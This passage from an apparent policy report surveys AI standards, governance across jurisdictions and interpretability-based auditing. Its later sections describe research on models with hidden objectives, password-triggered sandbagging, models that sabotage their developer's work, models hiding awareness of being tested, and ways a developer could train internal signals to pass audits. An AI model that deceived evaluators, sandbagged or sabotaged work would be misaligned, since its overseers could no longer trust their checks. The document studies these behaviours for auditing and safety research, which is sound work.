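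Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, argue that private standards for AI are "second-best", meaning far from ideal but better than government regulation. Ideally, experts who answer to the public would write precise rules, update them quickly and enforce them cheaply. No real institution can do all of this because the aims conflict. Democratic procedures take time, for instance, and detailed rules soon go out of date. Mueller and Yoo therefore compare standards with regulation as it exists.

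They think standards have four advantages. Companies can try competing approaches and learn which works, and the people who write the standards understand the technology. Standards can also be revised faster than new laws can be passed, and they can spread to other countries without a treaty. They admit that nobody has to comply, that the industry may capture the process, that a standards body may standardise a practice too early, and that rival governments may fight over standards. They believe that good procedures and government support can control these problems.

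The argument that private certification can spread across borders faster than government agreements is convincing, within limits. Accreditors in the United States, Canada, Britain and India took up ISO/IEC 42001 within a few years, while governments were still arguing over far less detailed commitments. Companies in the United States and Estonia can get the same certificate.

Their optimism about compliance depends more on which standards they have in mind. They cite the success of internet and mobile network standards. A company that ignores an internet standard soon suffers, because its products can't communicate with anyone else's. Heron still works well if its developer ignores a safety standard, and the developer may even save money. Information security, another of their examples, is a closer comparison, because customers often demand certificates for it. But a bank can suffer directly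 from a supplier's poor security, whereas the victims of a pathogen made with Heron's help might never have bought anything from its developer.

Mueller and Yoo also mainly compare private standards with traditional regulation, and acknowledge that a complete comparison would include combinations of the two. For frontier models, a combination looks more promising than either alone. Experts could write the tests and a government could require developers to pass them, roughly as SOLAS uses classification societies.

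### Twenty sets of rules

A combination of that kind works across borders only if governments require similar things. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined the rules of the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own. They looked for provisions on assessing serious risks, evaluating models, banning certain uses or capabilities, and reporting incidents. They also recorded where they had confirmed that a provision didn't exist. The study is a working paper with data up to 30 July 2026.

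Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of the four areas, so governments largely agree on which subjects to cover, but they agree much less on what anyone has to do. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments didn't define general-purpose AI. Only the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. Almost none of the public bodies that evaluate models had the power to act on their findings.

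Existing duties mostly fall on the companies that use or sell AI. Reporting rules often come from older laws on other subjects, as they did in the Medicare case, where Australian law put any duty to report on the victim. Prohibitions concerned what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. An evaluator can test before release whether Heron can write a computer virus, but cannot certify that a customer will never ask it to write one.

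Schwab and colleagues' findings imply that a certifier would have no common legal requirement to check, though they don't study certification itself. The same certificate might satisfy a binding duty in Estonia, follow a recommendation in a second country and have no relevance in a third. Global ACI's model clause can't solve this problem, because accreditors can vouch for a certifier's competence only once someone has decided what it should certify.

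Researchers disagree about whether the EU's rules could become the common requirement. Schwab and colleagues describe the argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere but give full documentation only to Europeans, since extra paperwork is cheap compared with training. The opposing argument is that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself, and making a separate model for each market would cost too much. Both arguments may be partly right. Heron's developer would probably not train a less safe version for Australia, but it could still withhold the outside evaluation it gave to the AI Office.

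## The proposal to base private oversight on interpretability

An auditor can certify a company under ISO/IEC 42001 without looking inside any of its models. In *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) propose that private oversight begin with a model's internal workings. They argue that behavioural tests can't verify these workings, so private auditors, certifiers and insurers need evidence about what causes a model's behaviour. They expect mechanistic interpretability, which looks for those internal causes, to supply it. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu all list their affiliation as Lexsi Labs, a company that works on interpretability and could gain if certifiers and insurers asked for such evidence.

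### A model built for its auditors

Sengupta and colleagues want developers to plan for inspection before training starts. A model would consist of modules that an auditor can examine one at a time. Few parts would be active at once, and each part would represent few unrelated concepts. They accept that these constraints may make the model somewhat less capable.

The model would also have audit hooks, points at which it writes a permanent record of what it computed that nobody could alter. If Heron refused a question from the Estonian hospital, the log would show which internal components led to the refusal. Provenance tracking would keep the history of the model's internal representations, so that an auditor could trace the information behind a decision back through the model.

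How much people could see would depend on their role. Sengupta and colleagues take this idea from LoBOX, a framework based on the view that full transparency may be neither feasible nor desirable. A patient might get a short reason for Heron's refusal, and a certifier might get the test results, but only an auditor could examine the components.

A certifier could then repeat an internal test on every new version of Heron to check whether the components behaved as before. An insurer could study how easily the components that produce refusals fail, and the Australian bank could require traceable decisions in its contract.

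The idea is also attractive for oversight across borders, though that isn't the paper's main subject. If the London evaluator could establish which components make Heron refuse questions about pathogens, the finding would be true of Heron in both Canberra and Tallinn. Each regulator could apply its own law to it, and the developer would go through only one inspection.

No frontier developer appears to have built a model this way. Sengupta and colleagues suggest starting with pilot audits of medium-sized open models. They concede that mechanistic methods take a lot of expert labour and don't yet scale to frontier models. They also warn of "explanation theater", in which a convincing account of a model fails under scrutiny and gives an audit false authority.

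### How the tools work

Feature attribution estimates how much each part of an input contributed to an output. SHAP, a popular method, changes or removes parts of the input in many combinations and averages the effects. Suppose a lending model predicts a 10% risk of default for the average applicant and 40% for one woman. SHAP might attribute 20 of the extra 30 percentage points to her income and 10 to her address. SHAP needs only black-box access, but it describes how outputs vary with inputs and doesn't examine the steps in between.

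A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict something, such as whether a prompt is about pathogens. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that probes detect correlations, so Heron's activations might contain the information that a prompt is about pathogens even if Heron never uses it.

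Single neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers try to solve this problem by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder. It learns a large dictionary of "features" and represents each set of activations as a combination of a few of them. Researchers then label a feature, for example as "laboratory equipment", based on the texts that activate it.

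Activation patching goes further, because the evaluator changes the computation and watches what happens. The numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator gives Heron two prompts that differ in one word, one about growing anthrax at home and the other about growing yeast. Heron refuses the first with a probability of 0.95 and the second with a probability of 0.05. The evaluator saves the activations from the anthrax prompt and runs the yeast prompt again, this time replacing the activations of one component, A, with the saved ones. The probability of refusal rises to 0.77. Component A has restored

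$$\frac{0.77-0.05}{0.95-0.05}=0.80,$$

or 80%, of the difference between the two prompts. Patching component B raises the probability only to 0.14, which is 10% of the difference, and patching component C changes nothing.

Suppose the evaluator now switches A off during the anthrax prompt, and the probability of refusal falls only from 0.95 to 0.90 because other components take over. An auditor who ran only the first test would call A the main cause of the refusal, and one who ran only the second would call it almost irrelevant, even though both measured correctly.

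Causal abstraction tests a guess about the algorithm a model follows. Perhaps Heron classifies whether the topic is dangerous, then whether the user wants instructions, and refuses if both answers are yes. The evaluator looks for the place in the network that holds the first answer. Researchers usually find it by training an alignment map, a function that translates the network's activations into the variables of the proposed algorithm. She then copies the activations at that place from a prompt about anthrax into a request for instructions on growing yeast, and checks whether Heron now refuses, as it should if the guess is right. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted result.

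### Whether auditors need to look inside

Two of the three, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), later defended the claim about behavioural tests in more detail in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. They observe that a model which hides an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one, so more tests of the same kind can't distinguish them. This is a good argument, and the problem already affects real evaluations, since Apollo gave no formal assessment of a Claude model that kept saying it was being tested.

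The argument is narrower than the 2025 paper implies. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are enough to show that a model has a capability or to set limits on its bias. If Heron writes a working computer virus in a test, nobody needs to look at its activations to know that it can. The difficulty is in showing that something is absent, such as a hidden objective in Heron.

Private bodies may not need causal evidence for most of their work. The Estonian hospital wants to know whether its chatbot gives correct answers, which a tester can check by reading them. An insurer can price ordinary losses such as fraud without knowing which of the model's components were active. Causal evidence would matter more for rare disasters, but insurers are least able to cover those.

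Restricting what a model can do is another way to deal with hidden objectives. If an agent can't reach the internet or approve its own actions, it may do little harm whatever it is trying to achieve. Seth and Sankarapu regard such controls as complementary to internal evidence, because the controls protect people only while they work. OpenAI's controls failed in the Hugging Face attack.

The remaining claim, that interpretability can supply the evidence, is the most doubtful. Two of its original supporters, Seth and Sankarapu, wrote in 2025 that mechanistic interpretability provides what private oversight needs, but a year later they called it "not yet mature enough to close that gap on its own".

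### Explanations that fit too easily

The results of attribution methods can be deliberately manipulated. Sengupta and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Slack and colleagues that exploited the way SHAP alters inputs. Many of the altered inputs look unlike any real person, so a dishonest lender can build a system that recognises them and treats them fairly while discriminating against real applicants. SHAP then attributes the decisions to harmless features. An auditor who could read the system's code and weights would be much more likely to find the trick, which supports the case for inspecting a system's internals.

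Mechanistic methods have a problem even when nobody is cheating. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the field's own criteria lead to a single explanation of a behaviour. They trained a network to compute XOR, a logical operation that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could list every possible circuit, meaning every subset of the network's parts that might compute XOR on its own.

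They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, with an average of about 536 valid interpretations each. That makes more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another. They also started with two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places that might implement them. Both fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether. In further experiments, they tested networks of different sizes, and none had exactly one interpretation of its circuits.

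These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues say that large language models may behave differently. The number of explanations fell as they trained a network on more tasks at once, up to four, which gives some hope that the problem is smaller in a model that does thousands of things. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that recognises handwritten digits. They think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should have to show why.

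On a practical view that Méloux and colleagues discuss, an explanation only has to predict and control a model's behaviour, and several explanations may do that equally well. Whether this matters to an auditor depends on what the auditor is asking. If every valid explanation of a lending model leaves out ethnicity, a regulator may not care which one is right, but if half of them include it, the auditor can't report whether the model uses ethnicity.

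Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found a more basic weakness in causal abstraction. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, for any algorithm and any network that solve the same task, there is an alignment map that matches one to the other, provided there is no limit on the map's complexity. They then trained such maps on language models. The task was to complete sentences like "Anna and Mark went to the shop. Mark gave a drink to", where the answer is "Anna". The maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy even on untrained models with random weights.

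The flexible map had evidently done the computation itself. A perfect score therefore proves little unless the auditor limits the map. Researchers usually allow only linear maps, which can rotate the activations but can't perform complicated calculations on them. This restriction avoids the result Sutter and colleagues proved, but it assumes that the model stores information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support for the assumption, since it reports no known case of a large pretrained language model storing a causal variable non-linearly.

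Even a linear map can mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes maps that link unrelated features to imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The simplest maps, which only rotate the activations, sometimes failed to find anything meaningful. Somewhat more flexible linear maps found more but made false discoveries more likely. An auditor has to balance the risk of missing something meaningful against the risk of a false discovery, and there is no accepted rule for doing so.

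### Whether two auditors would agree

A certificate is little use abroad if a second auditor would have reached a different conclusion. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested whether two competent analysts would agree if they examined the same model with the same software but chose different reasonable settings. Mahale used GPT-2 small, an old and very small language model, on the task about Anna and Mark, and varied seven choices, including how to search for a circuit, how to disable the rest of the model, and how to score the result. A fixed program turned each circuit into the kind of statement a company might file under the EU's AI Act.

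Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a statement. Two statements chosen at random differed 73% of the time. The most common statement (41% of the total) attributed the behaviour to parts spread widely across the model's early layers. The next most common (28%) attributed it to a few parts in the late layers. A regulator who received both would have to conclude that at least one analyst was wrong or that the statements meant very little.

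Mahale proposes a test for deciding when such a claim is fit to file. If $\pi^*$ is the share of reasonable analyses that support the most common claim, and $\alpha$ is the amount of disagreement a regulator will tolerate, the claim passes when

$$\pi^* \geq 1-\alpha.$$

Even with a generous tolerance of 20% disagreement, at least 80% of the analyses would have to agree, but only about 40% did. Fixing the scoring method, the most influential choice, still left 59% of pairs in disagreement.

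The headline figure exaggerates the problem somewhat, because much of the disagreement came from comparing circuits of different sizes. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and left size out of the statement, only 27% of pairs differed, and at equal sizes the circuits were more consistent than random ones. The study is also a single-author preprint about one model and one task. But Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) report similar instability in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They found that small changes in the data or settings produce very different circuits, and they want researchers to publish measures of stability routinely.

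Sparse autoencoders also vary between training runs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, autoencoders with about 131,000 features shared only 30% of them. If the London evaluator reported that a "pathogen" feature stayed inactive, an Australian team that trained its own autoencoder might not find that feature.

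The missing 70% of features may matter less than it seems. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) found that the features that reappear carry most of the useful information. The others respond mainly to rare details of wording, and together they occupy regions of the activations that do reappear. An auditor could therefore rely on the stable features for most purposes. But a secret phrase that unlocked harmful behaviour would also be a rare detail of wording, so the feature that responds to it might be among those the auditor set aside.

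Shared benchmarks can at least show which interpretability methods work better. Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025), in *MIB*, compared methods on four tasks and five models. Methods that estimate each part's influence, or learn which parts to keep, were best at locating circuits. The best method for finding a particular variable inside a model was a form of causal abstraction in which researchers specify the variable in advance. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons.

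That last result is a problem for audits. A method that works only when its target is specified in advance can help check whether Heron represents pathogens, but auditors searching for a hidden objective have no such specification. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a later competition on the same benchmark, combining several methods improved the search for circuits, and non-linear methods were much better at finding variables. The second gain needs careful checking, given what Sutter and colleagues achieved with flexible maps on random networks.

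### Asking the model

Asking Heron why it did something would take much less work. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Brundage and colleagues classify access to the chain of thought as "gray-box", between black-box and white-box, and developers are more willing to share it than the weights.

However, a model produces its explanation in the same way as any other text. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026), a preprint about British policing, reviews the evidence on whether such explanations are accurate. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models' step-by-step explanations often leave out the factors that determined the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues found the same in commercial models under realistic conditions in 2025. Barez and colleagues concluded that written reasoning shouldn't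 count as evidence of interpretability. A police officer who reads a model's summary of a suspect's risk can't tell whether the reasons given are the real ones or merely plausible.

Written reasoning is still useful for finding problems. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack learned much of what they know about the agents' motives from it. If Heron writes that it plans to deceive its evaluator, the evaluator should take that seriously, but she can't infer much from its absence. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes detected a sharp drop in a model's internal tendency to refuse partway through its reasoning, before the final answer. Anyone who read only the output would have missed the drop.

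A model's reasoning may also be becoming less useful as evidence. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of earlier models. An audit method that depends on readable reasoning could therefore lose its value with the next release, even if no developer intends this.

### What laws and standards accept

No law or standard appears to accept an interpretability result as proof that a frontier model is safe. The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring one. The passages Mahale quotes require companies with high-risk systems to document "the general logic of the AI system" and assess the technical measures that help people interpret its outputs. People subject to certain decisions have a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role. These rules concern products such as hiring software more than a general-purpose model like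 Heron, and a company could probably comply without identifying any circuits in its model.

The Act also calls for the people who oversee high-risk systems to be able to "correctly interpret" the output. Seth and Sankarapu object that it doesn't define how accurate the interpretation must be or how anyone should verify it, so an unverified chart of attributions might be enough to comply. For agents, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) predicts that compliance will depend more on records of inputs, software tools, approvals and outcomes than on the model's written reasoning. An audit hook that kept these records would be useful even if nobody could interpret the model's activations.

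EU rules can give evaluators access to a frontier model's internal activations, but they set no score that Heron would have to reach. California's SB 813 would allow probes or patching but wouldn't make their results conclusive in court. Seth and Sankarapu list 21 laws, bills and voluntary frameworks and conclude that many of them presume deeper verification than outsiders can carry out. However, they checked only four against the original text, and deciding what a law presumes takes a lot of judgement.

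The proposal includes a voluntary trial to find out what evidence from inside a model can establish. Heron's developer would make a specific claim, such as that the model reliably refuses requests for detailed instructions on making biological weapons. It would support the claim with a probe that recognises such requests, a patching experiment that identifies the components behind the refusal, and a comparison showing that this mechanism appeared during safety training. An independent evaluator would try to reproduce all three and publish the results, including any failures. The probe would need to score at least 0.95 on new examples, meaning that it ranks a randomly chosen dangerous request above a randomly chosen harmless one at least 95% of the time.

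Requiring all three is sensible, because a developer would find it harder to fake all of them than to fake one. But ordinary tests can already examine the claim in the example fairly well. The trial excludes claims that an evaluator can't check on a set of test cases, which seems to rule out "Heron has no hidden objective", the kind of claim that made internal evidence necessary. Seth and Sankarapu also think the full set of tests isn't yet feasible for the largest models. They say that if the trial fails, governments should ask developers to prove less.

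A probe that scores well in tests can also raise mostly false alarms in use if deceptive answers are rare. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught at least 95% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of honest ones. Suppose one in 10,000 of Heron's answers were deceptive. Among a million answers, such a probe would catch at least 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

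### One test for differently built models

A regulator in Australia that wanted to run the same internal test on Heron and a Chinese rival couldn't specify the test by naming components, because a component in Heron has no obvious counterpart in a model with a different number of layers and different training. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) approaches the problem by reducing each network to a simpler chain of representations and comparing those chains. But more than one mapping can link a network to its simplified version, so it is still unclear which explanation to trust.

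A shared test would therefore have to specify the claim, the test prompts and the method for finding the relevant components, and let the components differ. The countries would also need to agree on what the claim means. A probe for "harmful manipulation" is trained on labelled examples, and if Estonian and Australian law define the term differently, the two countries need different labels. The evaluator could reuse the activations but would have to train and check a second probe.

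The standard would also have to specify the settings that Mahale varied. If it specified all of them, auditors would agree almost automatically because they would be running the same calculation, but they could all miss the same problem. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) offers a checklist for claims about circuits and a tool that uses a language model to check whether a written explanation includes the necessary evidence. These could catch careless reports, but they wouldn't show that the evidence was sound.

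A better check is to try the test on models in which the organisers have planted flaws, as in experiments on hidden objectives. They would need to do this for several designs, since a probe score of 0.95 that is reassuring for one model might mean little for another. They would also have to keep some prompts and methods secret. A developer that knew the test could train Heron to produce internal signals that pass it but have little to do with how the model behaves in use. Brundage and colleagues describe this general danger as Goodhart's law, which holds that once a measure becomes a target, people improve the measure at the expense of what it stood for.

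Regulators could use such a test before it met all these conditions, as long as they did not treat a clean result as a reason to demand less testing. Estonia or Australia could reasonably demand more testing if a probe suggested that Heron had classified a request as dangerous and answered it anyway.

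## Experiments in finding a model's hidden objectives

An auditor who finds no hidden objective in a model usually can't tell whether one exists. Researchers therefore practise on models with known faults. In these exercises, called auditing games, one group trains a model to pursue a hidden objective, and another group tries to discover it without being told what it is.

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors need white-box access to the model and "outside-the-box" access to material such as the developer's data. So far, the games have given clearer evidence that auditors need the data than that they need white-box access.

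### The blind audit of March 2025

Samuel Marks of Anthropic and his co-authors ran a game in which auditors had to find the one motive behind a model's many odd habits. Most later games are modeled on it. Developers often train a model using a second one, the reward model, which scores its answers. Reward models have biases, and Marks's group trained a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit them without admitting it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which reuses the game, describes dozens of resulting habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips.

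Three of the four teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that success depended heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed. Ordinary questions could reveal the chocolate, but the model had learned not to explain it. Auditors who had the data could search it for whatever had taught the model its habits.

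Interpretability helped some auditors in this game, but Anthropic explains that it did so by leading them from a strange behaviour back to the training data responsible. Semantic search, which finds passages by meaning instead of exact wording, could do much of this without looking inside the model. Marks later wrote that training data was easier to understand without interpretability than his group had realised.

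Four teams are too few to determine how much each kind of access helped, since the team that failed may also have been less skilled or less lucky. The same people can't repeat the experiment once they know the answer.

### Replacing the auditors with agents

Researchers can have AI agents play the same game any number of times, starting fresh each time. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an agent with chat, data search and interpretability tools won Marks's game in 13% of attempts. The agent often stuck with an early guess. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

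In one successful attempt, the agent used interpretability to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed the guess by asking questions. The researchers found that both interpretability and semantic search were key to winning. However, they had used this game while developing the agent, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar game.

Even the 42% rate would make a clean audit weak evidence. Suppose an Australian regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that Heron has a hidden objective. Suppose also that the agents would find it 42% of the time and would never accuse an innocent model. If they report nothing, the chance that Heron has a hidden objective is still

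$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.58}{0.10 \times 0.58 + 0.90} \approx 0.06,$$

or 6%. With a single agent that succeeds 13% of the time, it would be about 9%.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. They made 56 versions, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a country. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations, others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained every version not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

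An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation by making ten guesses, and succeeded if any was right. The table gives some of the results.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent asks questions and gives instructions | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper model | The model continues many pieces of raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
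| User sampling with a helper model | The model writes what the user might say next | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | The model continues answers whose first words the helper chose | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from another auditing agent | The investigator reads test conversations made with standard scenarios | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool alters activations to push the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

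The three best tools were all black-box and used a helper model to come up with inputs. Without the helper, the agent had to think of the inputs itself, and the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

White-box tools helped most with the easiest targets, the versions that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, where they raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Against versions with the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with ordinary chat. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words, gave little benefit overall.

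One exception was a version that criticised AI regulation, which was among the easiest targets. The agent identified it in one of 16 attempts by chatting, eight with a sparse autoencoder and 15 by prefilling with a helper.

The investigating agent was part of the problem, because it failed to use relevant evidence that some of its tools produced. One model under investigation cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into its code. The autoencoder showed features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Honesty steering also made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent pursued those. A more capable agent or an experienced person might get more out of the same tools.

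These results are evidence against the claim that auditors always need to see a model's internals, but they don't show that ordinary public access is enough. A public chat service normally adds its own formatting to every request. To use the best tool, the London evaluator would need Heron's developer to let it send raw text, which is a much smaller concession than showing it the weights.

### False alarms

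Every AuditBench model has something wrong with it, so the benchmark can't measure how often an auditor would flag a harmless one. Two other blind games included harmless models.

The UK AI Security Institute and its partners studied sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it could. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models. Two performed badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but could have distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. An auditing team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to question the models and apply probes.

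The auditors classified only one model correctly. They missed one sandbagger and flagged all three innocent models. A probe for deception had correctly pointed to one sandbagger on many tests, but the distracting habits also triggered probes, so the team didn't know when to trust the results.

The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored a sandbagger's full performance, which exposed the sandbagger the team had missed. But models that weren't sandbagging sometimes improved too, and the final score was still only two out of five. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging, which is easier than detecting it.

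This supports Casper and colleagues in a different way from the interpretability experiments. The most effective method required permission to change the model, but nobody had to understand its activations. The game was also harder than many real audits would be, because the opposing team had built its models to defeat the auditors.

Anthropic's own auditors did far better on an easier test. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested five versions of Claude, three of which sabotaged the company's work. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model. Sam Bowman, who judges models in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to review the results and identify the saboteurs. He classified all five models correctly.

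The agent's summaries exposed only one of the three saboteur models, because they missed the few damning conversations among thousands that were merely odd. Bowman found the other two by reading the conversations with the worst scores. But nobody had trained these models to hide, which made the auditing easier. One wrote in its reasoning that its real goal was to sabotage Anthropic.

False alarms would be a particular problem for a private certifier. If it wrongly accused Heron of sandbagging, it might delay a useful product, lose its client and face a lawsuit. It would therefore have a reason to demand very strong evidence before reporting anything, which would make it miss more real problems.

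### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

Some doubts about interpretability come from researchers in the field. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders could help recognise harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model. The test included kinds of jailbreak (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) that hadn't appeared in training.

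An ordinary linear probe separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, scoring above 0.999 out of 1 on unfamiliar examples. No single autoencoder feature matched it. Small groups of features did nearly as well as the probe on familiar examples but worse on unfamiliar ones. The researchers had hoped the features would do better than the probe on unfamiliar examples, because features that match real concepts should carry over to new cases. The autoencoders helped the team notice accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples, but the team decided to focus on other methods.

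Marks objected that the experiment mostly tested whether a classifier works better when it relies on a few concepts. That claim could be false even if the autoencoders were perfect. He thinks interpretability is most valuable where nobody can collect examples that isolate the problem. A hidden objective nobody has identified may be such a case. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the decision was also based on several other failed attempts and on the autoencoders' known defects.

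Other work has mostly supported DeepMind's side. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) matched several apparent successes of autoencoders with simpler methods. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features in an artificial test where those features were known. These results are stronger evidence against autoencoders than against white-box access, because DeepMind's successful probe also reads activations.

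### When the model misleads its auditor

Interpretability should be most useful when a model's own account is false. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this with 720 small models that had learned secret rules. In one illustration, a model violates a safety policy if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Some models gave the true rule when asked, some gave no explanation, and some confidently described a false one. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict the rest.

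When the explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they were false or missing, the best tools, which measure how strongly each part of the input affects the decision, improved accuracy by three to five percentage points. Sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what internal evidence can add. Let $A_{\text{out}}$ be the best accuracy an auditor could achieve from the model's answers and explanations, and $A_{\text{in}}$ the best with internal evidence as well. Then

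$$0 \leq A_{\text{in}} - A_{\text{out}} \leq \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}I},$$

where $I$ is the information about the model's decisions that the internal evidence adds to what the auditor already has. If $I$ is 0.02 nats (a fair coin toss carries about 0.69), accuracy can rise by at most 10 percentage points. If the answers already reveal the rule, $I$ is zero and looking inside can't help, however good the tool.

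### Reading Claude before its release

Anthropic now uses interpretability in its audits of new Claude models. One of its tools, the natural language autoencoder, uses one copy of a model to describe an activation in ordinary sentences, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction.

In Marks's game, auditors who had this tool but not the training data found the hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time. Auditors without the tool succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. This is probably the best evidence that examining a model's internals can partly replace access to its training data, though auditors with the tool still failed in at least 85% of attempts.

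Anthropic used the tool in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview before their release. The results suggested that both models suspected they were being tested, and did so more often than they said. In a test of destructive behaviour while coding, the descriptions showed this suspicion 16% of the time, although Claude never mentioned it. The figure was 26% on a standard set of programming problems and below 1% in real conversations. The low figure for real conversations is reassuring, since a tool that reported suspicion indiscriminately would have reported it there too.

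Apollo Research declined to formally assess Opus 4.6 after the model kept remarking that it was being tested. Anthropic could also look for suspicion that the model didn't express, using descriptions of its reasoning. But these descriptions sometimes include details that were never in the conversation, and false claims about the model's reasoning are harder to catch than these. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes in the descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods.

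*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, introduced another tool, the Jacobian lens. It estimates which words each activation makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later, on average across a thousand texts. It showed words such as "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit a reward model's biases, and "secretly" and "trick" in one trained to write malicious code. A blind auditor would learn less from these words than someone who already knows what the model was trained to do.

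When the researchers also suppressed the representations of words such as "fake" and "fictional" during safety tests, some models showed malicious tendencies that they had otherwise concealed. An auditor with only black-box access couldn't run that experiment, and it addresses a problem that more questioning may make worse. In its basic form, however, the lens covers only concepts that the model can express as a single token, which is a word or part of one.

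### Planted and natural faults

Planted objectives may be easier to find than ones that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model, whereas a fault that arises naturally could be more spread out. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes a model trained to keep a word secret whose activations became so biased towards the word that white-box tools worked unrealistically well.

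Training can also distort the results in the other direction. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 of the Pando models with a method that damaged their general abilities less. The logit lens improved most on the models whose abilities recovered most. In another collection of 19 models, it also worked better on those that had kept more of their original abilities. Some of Pando's negative results may therefore be due more to damage to the models than to the tools being useless.

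A test on faults that nobody had planted gave discouraging results. For *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of unexpected behaviours from models' responses, mostly to real users' prompts. For example, the open-weight model Gemma 3 27B gave the range of a small program's output as 2 to 9, instead of 2 to 11, in 26 of 30 answers. After the researchers renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30.

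They then asked an AI agent to predict whether changes like this would alter a model's behaviour. The agent did no better with sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders or activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations) than by reading the conversation alone. The tools usually described both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them. Three of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic, which developed one of the tools, so the negative result is unlikely to reflect hostility towards them.

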